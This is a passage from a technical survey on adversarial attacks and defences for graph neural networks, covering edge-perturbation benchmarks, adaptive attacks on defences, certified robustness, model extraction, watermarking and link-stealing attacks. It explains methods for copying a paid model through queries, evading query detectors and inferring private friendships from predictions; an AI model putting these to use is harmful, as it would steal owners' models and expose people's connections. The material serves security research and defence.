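| Nettack | 29.6 | 33.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 29.6 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 10.9 | 21.9 | 24.9 |

Nettack is among the strongest attacks on the citation graphs but almost useless on the Wikipedia graphs. A fraud detector tested only with Nettack could therefore seem safe even if a single well-chosen edge would fool it on most targets. The L¹D-RND results on the Wikipedia graphs are unreliable because their standard deviation between runs is about 30 points.

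One edge misled an average of 34.0% of targets on the heterophilic graphs and 27.8% on the homophilic ones, across all attacks and undefended models. Five edges misled 46.9% and 52.2%, respectively. The first edge seems to do more harm in a heterophilic graph than in a homophilic one, and further edges seem to add less.

### Few attacks finish on a larger graph

Ngo and colleagues stopped any computation that ran longer than 120 hours. On OGB-ARXIV, which is small by industrial standards, only three attacks and two victim models finished. FGA and the projected gradient attack ran out of memory. Nettack took about 21 minutes to find one edge for one target, while SGA took about half a second after training its surrogate.

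| Attack | GCN, one edge | GCN, five edges | GraphSAGE, one edge | GraphSAGE, five edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| L¹D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |

These are evasion rates, and retraining changed them very little. They seem to contradict earlier tests by Geisler and colleagues, in which PR-BCD misled a GCN on this graph far more often than SGA did. In those tests PR-BCD used the victim's own gradients, whereas here it used gradients from a separately trained GCN. An attack can therefore be excellent for auditing one's own model but mediocre for an outsider without access to the victim's gradients.

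### How defences work

The simplest defences delete suspicious edges before training. GCN-Jaccard scores the similarity of two papers by dividing the number of words they share by the number that occur in either. Two papers with 20 distinct words each and five in common score 5/35, or 0.14. Because attacks tend to connect dissimilar nodes, the owner removes every edge whose score is below a threshold. SVD-GCN instead replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns, such as large communities, so an isolated odd edge tends to disappear.

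GNNGuard reweights messages inside the model. In every layer, it measures the cosine similarity between the representations of connected nodes, gives similar neighbours more weight and drops edges with very low weights. It also carries over part of the previous layer's weights so that the graph doesn't change abruptly from one layer to the next. Suppose a target has a genuine neighbour with the value 0.6 and similarity 0.8, and an attacker adds one with the value −2 and similarity 0.05. A plain average of the neighbours is −0.7. Weighting them by similarity gives

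$$\frac{0.8 \cdot 0.6 + 0.05 \cdot (-2)}{0.8 + 0.05} \approx 0.45,$$

so the false neighbour has little effect.

ProGNN learns a cleaner graph by alternating between training the GNN's weights and adjusting the edge weights. Its loss keeps the new graph close to the original and favours few edges, a simple overall structure and neighbours with similar features.

Other defences change the training. GRAND makes several copies of the data, sets the features of random nodes to zero in each, and trains the model to give consistent predictions across the copies. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked data. Ngo and colleagues left it out because it usually requires a clean graph, which the owner of a poisoned graph doesn't have.

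### What the defences achieved

The table shows the average misclassification rate over the seven attacks with one changed edge, first as evasion and then as poisoning. RUNG reduces the influence of neighbours whose features differ greatly from a node's own. RobustGCN represents each node as a probability distribution and gives less weight to neighbours with high variance.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Squirrel | Chameleon |
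|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 26.7 → 29.4 | 25.4 → 29.9 | 38.9 → 41.6 | 36.9 → 43.8 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 → 8.2 | 3.9 → 4.5 | 31.4 → 31.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GRAND | 16.3 → 20.8 | 20.5 → 23.5 | 4.4 → 9.5 | 2.3 → 4.8 |
| RUNG | 18.6 → 18.8 | 18.6 → 19.0 | 1.7 → 13.6 | 1.3 → 12.3 |
| RobustGCN | 26.8 → 30.2 | 22.0 → 27.2 | 26.3 → 33.7 | 25.0 → 31.6 |

GNNGuard was clearly the best defence on the homophilic graphs. Its average rate, including PubMed, was 5.01% for evasion and 5.92% for poisoning. With five edges, the average over both settings was 17.6%. RobustGCN did no better on Cora than an undefended GCN.

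The zeros for GNNGuard on Chameleon come from a failure of the defence, which scored neighbouring pages as so dissimilar that it removed every edge. The model then classified each page from its own features alone, so no change to the edges could affect it. The benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a poor classifier can still get a perfect score. Robustness figures of this kind should appear alongside accuracy on clean data.

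Two of Ngo and colleagues' conclusions don't fit these figures. They say GRAND deteriorates sharply on heterophilic graphs because its misclassification rate falls from about 19% to 3%, but a lower rate means that fewer attacks succeeded. They also say poisoning is generally easier to defend against than evasion, but with one changed edge, the misclassification rate was higher under poisoning in 36 of the 41 combinations of defence and graph for which they give averages. The clearest case is RUNG on the Wikipedia graphs, which stopped nearly all evasion attacks but let through 12% to 14% of poisoning attacks.

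### Attackers who know the defence

All of these averages come from attackers who didn't know about the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested defences against attackers who did. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven, each usually the most cited in its category. They designed an adaptive attack for each of the seven.

Defences that filter edges were easy to get around because an attacker who knows the filtering rule can consider only edges that pass it. A first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop, while one on SVD-GCN took three days. Ordinary attacks use up their allowed changes on edges that SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation of the graph erases, and the approximation also makes the gradients unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how well each possible edge fits the graph's strongest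 patterns and favoured edges that would survive, many of them connected to high-degree nodes. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora-ML brought the model's accuracy below 24%.

The first attacks on ProGNN worked only if the owner trained the model from the same random starting point as the attacker, so Mujkanovic and colleagues optimised the changes against several models at once. While searching for changes, they also left out a part of ProGNN's loss that blocked the gradients, but they always ran the final test against the complete defence.

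To compare models across budgets, they measured how much accuracy a model keeps above that of a plain neural network that ignores the edges:

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy after the strongest attack with budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of the plain network, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. Beyond $b_0$, the owner would get better accuracy from the plain network, which ignores the graph. For attacks on single nodes, the measure is the whole area under the curve.

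The adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN against attacks on the whole test set, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and a defence that replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median kept some advantage in some settings, but less than originally reported. Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned every defence for robustness against their own attacks, so poor tuning does not explain these results.

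Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, one of the seven defences. A rule for detecting suspicious edges can't restore a genuine edge that the attacker has removed.

The low rates for GNNGuard in the 2026 benchmark therefore measure its robustness to an attacker who prepares for an ordinary GCN. Ngo and colleagues chose this setting on purpose, and it is useful because many real attackers won't know which defence a company uses. But the rates are an optimistic estimate of GNNGuard's robustness to an attacker who does know. In one partial exception, a version of PR-BCD attacked the defended model directly, and its results differed only marginally from those of the ordinary version. This is weak evidence of robustness, because when a defence filters edges with a threshold, the gradients carry little information about the filtered edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that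 an attacker often has to soften or switch off the filter during the search to get useful gradients.

They also published their altered graphs as a quick test for others to use. A new defence that fails on any of them isn't robust, but one that passes must still be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model did more damage to it than attacks designed for other models.

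Researchers still use this test. *GPromptShield* (2026), on defending graph models that users adapt with prompts, uses about 2,700 of the test's graphs, with up to 15% of the edges changed. Adaptive attacks are also becoming more common. *RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that adds synthetic structure to the graph before training, and tests it against a version of Metattack that is adapted to the defence and changes 25% of the edges in the augmented graph. The defence still improved robustness, but the paper claims this only for the attacks it tested at that budget.

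### The separation principle

Someone who knew the worst possible attack could train the model against it directly. For changes to features, adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \Delta X \rVert \le \delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A, X + \Delta X),\, y\big).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and finding it by gradient steps at every stage of training is slow. Mafi and colleagues replace the search with the formula that also explains why feature attacks transfer between models, which they published in October 2026 and call the separation principle. For a GCN without the ReLU, it splits the strongest change into a weight part and a graph part. The graph part is proportional to $\sqrt{d_i + 1}$ at node $i$.

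The reason for the square root is a property of the GCN's normalised matrix. Let $u_i = \sqrt{d_i+1}$. One round of message passing gives node $i$ the value

$$(\hat A u)_i = \sum_{j} \frac{\sqrt{d_j+1}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}} = \frac{d_i+1}{\sqrt{d_i+1}} = \sqrt{d_i+1},$$

where the sum runs over $i$ and its neighbours. The pattern comes out unchanged, and no pattern can come out larger, because the largest eigenvalue of $\hat A$ is 1. A change with this shape therefore passes through any number of layers at full strength, while most others fade as neighbours average them out. When Mafi and colleagues replaced either part with a random one, the damage fell by a factor of four to five on graphs with continuous features.

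The principle also gives an attack on a single target. Here the graph part measures how strongly each node the attacker controls influences the target, and the weight part is the direction that most favours the second most likely class. With five feature changes per target on Cora, this attack misled a GCN on 23.0% of targets, compared with 19.5% for Nettack restricted to features. On Citeseer the rates were 19.5% and 10.5%. These rates are modest for five changes, because a single edge misled a GCN on about 30% of Cora targets in the 2026 benchmark. However, the two studies chose their targets differently.

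For the defence, which they call SepAT, Mafi and colleagues compute the worst change $\Delta X$ from the formula at each training step and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{|V_L|} \sum_{u \in V_L} \; \sum_{s = \pm 1} \big\lVert f_\theta(A, X + s\,\Delta X)_u - f_\theta(A, X)_u \big\rVert^2.$$

$V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the shift in the model's output when the features move forwards or backwards along the worst direction. It includes both signs because the ReLU responds differently to them. Shrinking the weights wouldn't help, since this would reduce the margins between classes by the same factor as the attack's effect.

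| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary → SepAT | Accuracy under attack, ordinary → SepAT |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% → 82.2% | 16.0% → 41.3% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% → 68.2% | 15.4% → 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% → 75.9% | 40.6% → 42.6% |

SepAT improved accuracy under attack on Cora and Citeseer with little loss of clean accuracy, but on PubMed it lost about as much clean accuracy as it gained under attack. More importantly, the attack in this table is the one the model trained against. Mafi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who chooses another direction, so SepAT hasn't yet passed the kind of test that the earlier defences failed.

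They also report that the attack beat gradient methods on average on three small heterophilic graphs. They give the largest eigenvalue of these graphs' normalised matrices as 2.2 to 2.3. It can't exceed 1 for an undirected graph, so they probably treated the links as directed, and the theorem doesn't cover directed graphs.

The formula isn't a guarantee either. An attack can move the real network's scores further than the formula without the ReLU predicts, although Mafi and colleagues state that this prediction is an upper limit. One counterexample is a single node with one feature $x$, first-layer weights 1 and −1, and second-layer weights 1 and 1. With the ReLU, the network computes $|x|$, so changing $x$ from 0 to 1 moves the score by 1. Without the ReLU, the weights cancel and the predicted change is zero.

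### Certificates from random noise

A certificate can prove that a given prediction is safe from attacks within a given budget, whereas testing a model with attacks cannot prove that it is safe. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

Randomised smoothing provides such proofs for almost any GNN. The owner makes many noisy copies of the graph, has the model classify the node in each, and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8, and the model classifies the node as "honest" in 90% of the copies. If an attacker adds one edge, the noise deletes it in 80% of the new copies, and these look exactly like noisy copies of the clean graph. The model therefore still classifies the node as "honest" in at least $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of all copies. With two added edges the minimum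 is $0.8^2 \times 0.9 = 57.6\%$, which is still a majority. With three it is 46.1%, so the certificate covers two added edges. The owner has to estimate the 90% from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

To cover deleted edges, the noise must also add edges, which is difficult in a sparse graph. If each of the 3.7 million node pairs in Cora had a 1% chance of flipping, the noise would add about 37,000 edges to a graph with about 5,000. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) solved this with separate probabilities for existing and absent edges, so that the noisy copies still resemble the original graph.

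Later work strengthened these guarantees. A certificate for one node assumes that the attacker spends the whole budget on that node. An attacker who targets many nodes must use a single altered graph, and each change affects only part of it. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses this to prove a limit on how many predictions can fail at once. *AuditVotes* (2025) improves the vote by repairing the noisy copies before classification and filtering the votes by the model's confidence.

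### Certificates against poisoning

Robustness to poisoning is harder to certify because the attacker also influences the weights. One approach uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn, to turn the two-level poisoning problem into a one-level problem that a solver can handle. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to produce the first certificates for GNNs against poisoned node features, including backdoors. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) extended it to false labels. The guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the label version handles at most 100 to 200 training labels.

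Another approach is to divide the data and let many models vote. A hash function, which assigns items to groups by a fixed rule, sorts the labels or edges into $k$ groups, and the owner trains one model on each group. A false label ends up in one group only, so it can change only one model's vote. If $n_1$ models vote for the winning class and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe from up to

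$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

false labels, or slightly fewer if the runner-up would win a tie. With 60 votes against 20, the attacker needs 20 false labels to force a tie. Even a unanimous vote is safe from at most $k/2$ changes, so a strong guarantee requires many groups.

*AGNNCert* (2025) divided graphs to certify predictions against any mix of edge, node and feature changes made after training. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) did the same for poisoning and tolerated up to 25 changed edges in node classification and 30 in graph classification. But when Gosch and colleagues reran this method for their 2026 paper on label and structure poisoning, its certified accuracy against changed edges was always below the accuracy of a plain network that ignores edges. That network is immune to changed edges, so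 a certificate that guarantees lower accuracy has no practical value.

The method performs poorly because graphs are sparse. With 80 groups, each model on Cora-ML gets about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote is right about 40% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN. With more than 50 groups of edges, almost no connections remain within a group.

Gosch and colleagues therefore fill in the missing data. Within each group, they spread the few known labels along the edges, train a GNN on the result and add its most confident predictions as further labels. To add edges, they use a first model to predict the nodes' classes, then connect nodes that probably share a class. They never exchange information between groups, so a poisoned item still affects only one vote. In a comparison of three types of GNN, filling in the data raised clean accuracy to about 80% when they certified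 against false labels, 76% against changed edges and 67% against both.

The structure certificate is still useful only in a narrow range, because its certified accuracy has to stay above the plain network's accuracy, which is between 68% and 74% on the four main graphs. On small graphs, the joint certificate for labels and edges works with only about ten groups and can hardly guarantee anything against a single poisoned item. Both types of certificate also depend on homophily. On synthetic graphs, the benefits began when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

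For false labels, Gosch and colleagues compared their method with the exact one on a two-class version of Cora-ML. When an attacker could change 5% of the labels, certified accuracy was 66.5% for their method and 68.7% for the exact one. At 10%, the figures were 36.2% and 32.6%. These tests used only 20 to 40 labels, so 5% means one or two false labels. Their method also runs on much larger graphs. The label certificate works on OGB-ARXIV, but the structure certificate does not, because finding new edges there takes too long.

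Certified budgets are still well below the budgets used in attacks on whole graphs. With 800 groups of edges, the limit for Cora-ML is 400 changes, about 5% of its 7,981 edges if each counts once, and certified accuracy reaches zero by that point. Mujkanovic and colleagues used budgets of up to 15%. With 80 groups of labels, the limit is 40 of 843 labels, just under 5%, while attackers in the label-poisoning tests changed up to 15%. These voting models may be more robust than the certificates prove. When Gosch and colleagues tested them with edges from an attack on an ordinary GCN, accuracy hardly changed, but that attack didn't take the groups into account.

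The comparison looks better for the defender when an attack targets a single node. A certificate covers any changes to the graph up to a fixed number, even if the attacker makes all of them next to one account. Attacks in the 2026 benchmark change one to five edges, far below the limit of 400. If the vote for a node is clear enough, the owner can rule out such an attack, whichever edges the attacker chooses.

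## Model extraction, which copies a model through its answers

A company that sells fraud scores can keep its model on its own servers and charge customers for each answer. A customer who buys enough answers can train a copy of the model on them and stop paying.

The attack has three steps.

1. Choose the query nodes, along with whatever features and edges the attacker can supply for them.
2. Send the queries to the victim model and record the label or posterior it returns for each node.
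3. Train a surrogate model on these answers as if they were true labels.

If $f_\theta$ is the victim, $Q$ the set of query nodes and $\phi$ the weights of the copy, the third step solves

$$\min_\phi \sum_{v \in Q} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\phi(v),\, f_\theta(v)\big).$$

Suppose a detector averages an account's single feature with those of its neighbours, and calls the account honest if the average exceeds a secret threshold between 0 and 1. If the detector returns the average minus the threshold, an attacker who knows the average can find the threshold with one query. If it returns only the label, the attacker can try an account with an average of 0.5, then one with 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the answer. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the threshold to within 0.001. To know an account's average, however, the attacker needs its neighbours' features as well as its own,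 a problem that doesn't arise when copying an image classifier.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of nodes that the copy labels correctly, while fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the victim. Suppose the victim is right on 80 of 100 nodes and the copy agrees with it on 90, so fidelity is 90%. If all ten disagreements are on nodes that the victim got right, the copy's accuracy is only 70%. If they are all on nodes that the victim got wrong and the copy gets right, its accuracy is 90%.

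Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, link accuracy and fidelity to different motives. An attacker who wants to use or sell the predictions needs an accurate copy, while one who wants to study the victim model in order to attack it needs a copy that matches its predictions, including its mistakes.

If two independently trained models each classify 80 of the same 100 nodes correctly, they must agree on at least 60. A fidelity of 70% may therefore show only that both models learned the same task.

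### What the attacker knows about the graph

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, sorted attackers by whether they know node features, edges, or a separate "shadow" graph from the same domain. They designed seven attacks on a two-layer GCN that returns only labels. The table shows fidelity for four of them and for a plain network that ignores edges. In the first three attacks, the attacker got answers for about 25% of the nodes.

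| What the attacker has | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the queried nodes and the edges around them | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Features of the queried nodes only | 82.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| All edges but no features | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.8% |
| A labelled shadow graph and no answers | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| Plain network using features only | 59.0% | 63.2% | 76.1% |

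In the first attack, the attacker doesn't know the features of the queried nodes' neighbours and estimates them from the known features of nodes within two steps. This raised fidelity on Cora from 86.9% to 89.6%. An attacker with features but no edges invents edges and keeps those that help a GNN reproduce the victim's answers. An attacker with edges but no features gives every node a unique identifier in place of its features. On Citeseer and PubMed, this copy was less faithful than the plain network.

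The shadow-graph attack never queries the victim, as Shen and colleagues point out. It trains a model on similar data, and on Cora that model was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.6% for the victim. The victim here was trained on about half of the graph, so the fidelity figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the first three rows. Adding the victim's answers for about 10% of the nodes, along with those nodes' features, raised fidelity on Cora only from 79.0% to 80.7%. An attacker who already has a good labelled graph may therefore gain little from extraction.

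Shen and colleagues also object that earlier attacks assumed the query nodes were part of the victim's training graph. In their tests, the victim trained on 20% of the nodes, the attacker queried a different 30%, and the remaining 50% were used for testing. If the attacker has no edges, the attack first connects nodes with similar features and then refines the connections.

They also varied what the victim returned. One victim, trained on PubMed, was 92.4% accurate. When it returned its internal representations, the copy reached 87.7% accuracy and 90.6% fidelity. When it returned only each node's position on a two-dimensional plot of those representations, the copy reached 82.3% accuracy and 84.6% fidelity. The plot alone would not have been enough, because the attacker in these tests also used class labels for the query nodes to train the last part of the copy.

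Later researchers have tried to learn more from each answer. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar representations to altered versions of the same input. The paper reports higher fidelity with fewer queries than its baseline.

### Extraction without any real data

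An attacker who has neither node features nor edges can fabricate both. In data-free extraction, a generator produces artificial graphs, and the attacker sends them to the victim model and trains the copy on its answers. The graphs don't have to resemble real payment or citation networks, as long as the victim's answers to them vary enough.

Model extraction has three common versions. The first trains the copy to match the victim's posteriors, which are its probabilities for each class. If the victim gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the copy gives 0.9 and 0.1, their labels agree, but training can still correct the copy's overconfidence. The second version uses only the victim's labels. The third also uses only labels, but trains two copies together and penalises differences between their predictions.

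### GraphIP-Bench

These studies are hard to compare because they differ in data, query budgets and attacker knowledge. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore ran twelve attacks and twelve defences under one protocol in *GraphIP-Bench*. They used ten graphs for node classification and five query budgets, and most results come from three runs. The victim model was usually a small two-layer GCN.

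Six of the attacks are based on those of Wu and colleagues, and three are data-free. The other three are AdvMEA, which adapts its queries as it goes; CEGA, which selects nodes that are central in the graph or whose predictions are uncertain; and Realistic, which trains an extra model to reconstruct edges.

Query budgets range from 0.05 to 1.00 times a reference size. On Computers, a graph of Amazon products, this meant that one of the data-free attacks used from 687 queries to 13,752, the number of nodes in the graph.

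At medium query budgets (0.25 to 0.50), the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs, and further queries added little. On Cora, CEGA's fidelity was 78.4% at the smallest budget, 91.5% at 0.25 and 93.7% at 1.00. Most attacks took a few minutes, even at the largest budget. The Realistic attack took between 90 minutes and 16 hours and was no more faithful overall.

On the seven homophilic graphs in the original protocol, hiding either the features or the edges made almost no difference. Averaged over these graphs and all budgets, the benchmark's version of Wu and colleagues' first attack had a fidelity of 83.8% with both, 84.7% with features only and 85.2% with edges only. With neither, it fell to 19.6%, while the best data-free attack reached 89.7%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the victim's answers matter more than which of the two inputs remains. This conflicts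 with Wu and colleagues' results on Citeseer, where the attack did about 25 points worse without the features.

On the three graphs added later, the attacks that normally need real data did just as well without it. This is also puzzling, and the paper doesn't explain it.

### Graphs that are harder to copy

The table shows the best fidelity at a budget of 0.25 for six graphs. For Computers, it gives the best result at the largest budget.

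| Graph | Homophily | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Best fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 0.80 | 3 | 78% | 95% |
| Cora | 0.81 | 7 | 79% | 92% |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 6 | 68% | 88% |
| AmazonRatings | 0.45 | 5 | 42% | 95% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 0.70 | 40 | 38% | 82% |
| RomanEmpire | 0.29 | 18 | 43% | 81% |
| Computers | 0.78 | 10 | 45% | 84% (largest budget) |

CiteSeer passed 90% at a budget of 0.50, but OGBN-Arxiv, RomanEmpire and Computers are exceptions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that heterophilic graphs are systematically harder to steal. RomanEmpire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article, fits this pattern, but AmazonRatings does not. They point out that the classes in AmazonRatings are ratings from 1 to 5, so neighbours with different labels may still have similar ratings.

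The number of classes may matter as much as homophily, because with more classes the attacker gets fewer examples of each and the copy has more wrong labels to choose from. At a budget of 0.25, AdvMEA's fidelity was only 21.9% on RomanEmpire, which has 18 classes. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a hidden assumption of homophily. But fidelity was also only 26.2% on OGBN-Arxiv, a graph with 40 classes in which 70% of edges join papers of the same class. Two heterophilic graphs are too few to separate the effect of homophily from that of the number of classes.

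The Computers graph is a different case because the victim model was unstable. Its accuracy averaged 44.6%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points between runs, while a wider GCN reached a steady 75.2%. Zhao and colleagues attribute CEGA's erratic results there to the graph's high average degree (36.8). That can't be the whole explanation, because Photo, a similar graph, has an average degree of 32.1 and is not one of the exceptions.

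With the data-free attack that uses only labels, all three copies of the Computers model put every node in a single class at every budget from 0.10 upwards. Their average fidelity was 28.4% at each of these budgets, which is how often the victim model predicted those classes. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test ten times per budget, three to six of the ten copies failed in this way.

### Making the answers less useful

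Some defences change or restrict the model's answers. The owner can add random noise to the scores, round them, or return only the label. GradRedir alters the answers to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. Other defences use query detection, which looks for customers whose queries seem designed for copying. PRADA does this by measuring distances between queries, and AdaptMisinfo gives misleading answers to queries that look suspicious.

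The table shows the protected model's accuracy, which is what honest customers get.

| Defence | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 67.8% | 78.0% |
| Weak noise | 79.4% | 67.6% | 77.9% |
| Strong noise | 79.2% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| Rounding to two bits | 73.3% | 53.9% | 77.6% |
| Label only | 79.6% | 68.8% | 78.2% |
| PRADA | 40.2% | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| AdaptMisinfo | 41.0% | 39.8% | 44.1% |
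| GradRedir | 79.8% | 68.4% | 78.3% |

Most of these defences did not make extraction much harder. Of the noise and rounding methods, only rounding to two bits substantially reduced the copies' fidelity. Two bits allow only four values. If these are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 all round to ⅓, so neither honest customers nor the attacker can tell which class the model predicted. Returning only the label still reveals the predicted class, which is all that a label-based attack needs.

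PRADA and AdaptMisinfo reduced fidelity the most, but AdaptMisinfo greatly lowered accuracy on all three graphs, and PRADA did so on Cora. Researchers developed both for image classifiers, where each query is independent of the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that detectors for GNNs should also examine the structure of the queries. An attacker could still try to evade such detectors by querying ordinary accounts that a real customer might ask about, or by spreading the queries over several customer accounts. Zhao and colleagues did not test detection across customers.

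### Watermarks and fingerprints

Other defences don't try to prevent copying. They aim to let the owner prove that a suspicious model is a copy.

To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give secret answers to secret inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. BackdoorWM uses a backdoor trigger, RandomWM uses a randomly generated graph, and ImperceptibleWM adjusts the model's internal representations. SurviveWM is meant to survive extraction. To fingerprint a model, the owner records its answers to selected queries without changing its weights.

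Zhao and colleagues ran all twelve attacks against each protected model and tested the copies for the mark. These are the results on Computers at a budget of 0.25.

| Method | Median fidelity of copies | Verification on the protected model | Verification on the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 71.1% | 100% | 59.2% |
| RandomWM | 85.3% | 100% | 14.7% |
| SurviveWM | 74.6% | 100% | 10.0% |
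| ImperceptibleWM | 84.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Integrity (fingerprint) | 49.1% | 100% | 48.0% |

A watermark can therefore work perfectly on the owner's model but be useless against a thief. In the fraud detector from the backdoor example, for instance, the second weight, 0.5, affects only accounts linked to the trigger, because the second feature is zero for all others.

If an attacker queries only ordinary accounts, the second weight never affects the answers. When the copy is trained, the gradient for that weight is always multiplied by a feature of zero, so if the weight starts at zero, it stays there. The copy ends up with weights (1, 0) and agrees with the original on every ordinary account. But it gives a fraudulent account with the trigger a score of −0.5 instead of 0.5, so the watermark is lost even if the attacker never knew it existed.

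A watermark is more likely to survive if its secret answers depend on the same weights as the ordinary answers, which may be why BackdoorWM did better than the others. But on RomanEmpire, BackdoorWM's verification rate on the copies was between 0% and 5.9% in all nine combinations of budget and answer type, so its success on Computers doesn't generalise.

The fingerprint's perfect score on the protected model is uninformative because the test compares the model's answers with themselves. On copies of the Computers model, the fingerprint matched about as often as ordinary predictions did. To use either method as evidence, the owner would also have to know how often an independently trained model passes the test. Computers has ten classes, so if a mark consists of secret labels, random guessing would match about 10% of them. A match rate of 10.0% therefore probably shouldn't persuade a court,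 though 59.2% might.

SurviveWM's apparent drop on Computers may come partly from the choice of test, because it scored only 11.1% there, not 100%, when Zhao and colleagues used a standard verification set on the protected models. On Cora, its rate was only 54% on the protected model and fell to about 14% on the copies, which supports the same general conclusion. The evidence from SurviveWM and BackdoorWM also weakened when Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests under the conditions of the original papers.

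### Privacy attack or theft of property?

Zhang and colleagues' survey of privacy in GNNs counts model extraction as a privacy attack. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) classes it as a threat to the model, and membership inference as a threat to the data. The second view fits the direct harm better, because the owner loses the value of collecting data, paying experts for labels and training the model, while the people in the data may lose nothing if the copy reproduces only general patterns.

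Membership and extraction attacks also respond differently to defences. When the model returned only labels, He and colleagues' membership attack did barely better than guessing, but Wu and colleagues' extraction attacks used only labels to begin with. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one record, but it still allows accurate answers about everyone else, and an attacker can train a copy on those answers.

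The reasons for calling model extraction a privacy attack are mostly indirect. A company may treat its model as confidential, and an attacker can use a faithful copy to prepare other attacks, including some on the training data. Whether the law treats such a copy as stolen property is a separate question. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the legal side of extraction, particularly intellectual property rights, as underexplored.

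## Link inference, which recovers private connections

A graph neural network's predictions can reveal whether two people are connected. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a social network that uses another company's tool to train a fake-account detector. If the social network sends that company some of the detector's predictions for debugging, the company may be able to work out which users are friends.

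Predictions reveal connections because message passing makes neighbours' outputs more alike. In the first worked example, accounts $a$ and $b$ would score 0.2 and 0.6 without their edge, but with it they both score 0.4. In a real graph they would have other neighbours, so the match would be less exact. In *GRID*, Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the posteriors of linked papers in Cora had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.63 for unlinked papers.

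### Comparing two posteriors

The basic attack queries the victim about two nodes, measures the distance between their posteriors, and predicts a link if the distance is below a threshold. One possible measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences. For the posteriors (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), it is

$$|0.8 - 0.7| + |0.1 - 0.2| + |0.1 - 0.1| = 0.2.$$

The distance from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) is 1.4. A threshold of 0.5 therefore predicts a link only for the first pair.

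He and colleagues tried eight measures of the distance between two nodes' posteriors. Correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the posteriors, usually worked best. They measured success by AUC, here the probability that a random linked pair ranks above a random unlinked one, so guessing scores 0.5. The basic attack scored 0.959 on Citeseer but only 0.630 on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset.

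An attacker who knows no links also has to find a distance threshold for deciding which pairs are linked. He et al. used a clustering algorithm to split the distances into two groups and treated the closer group as linked. This worked well on Citeseer, but on ENZYMES it put almost every pair in the linked group.

The attacker may also have the nodes' features (with a few labels), some of the real links, or a shadow dataset with its own graph. Any combination of these is possible, which gives eight levels of knowledge. Known links let the attacker train a classifier on pairs of posteriors. In these tests, the attacker knew half of all the links. With shadow data, the attacker learns from another graph what linked pairs look like. The table shows the AUC for seven of the eight levels, using the best shadow dataset in each case. COX2 is another chemical dataset.

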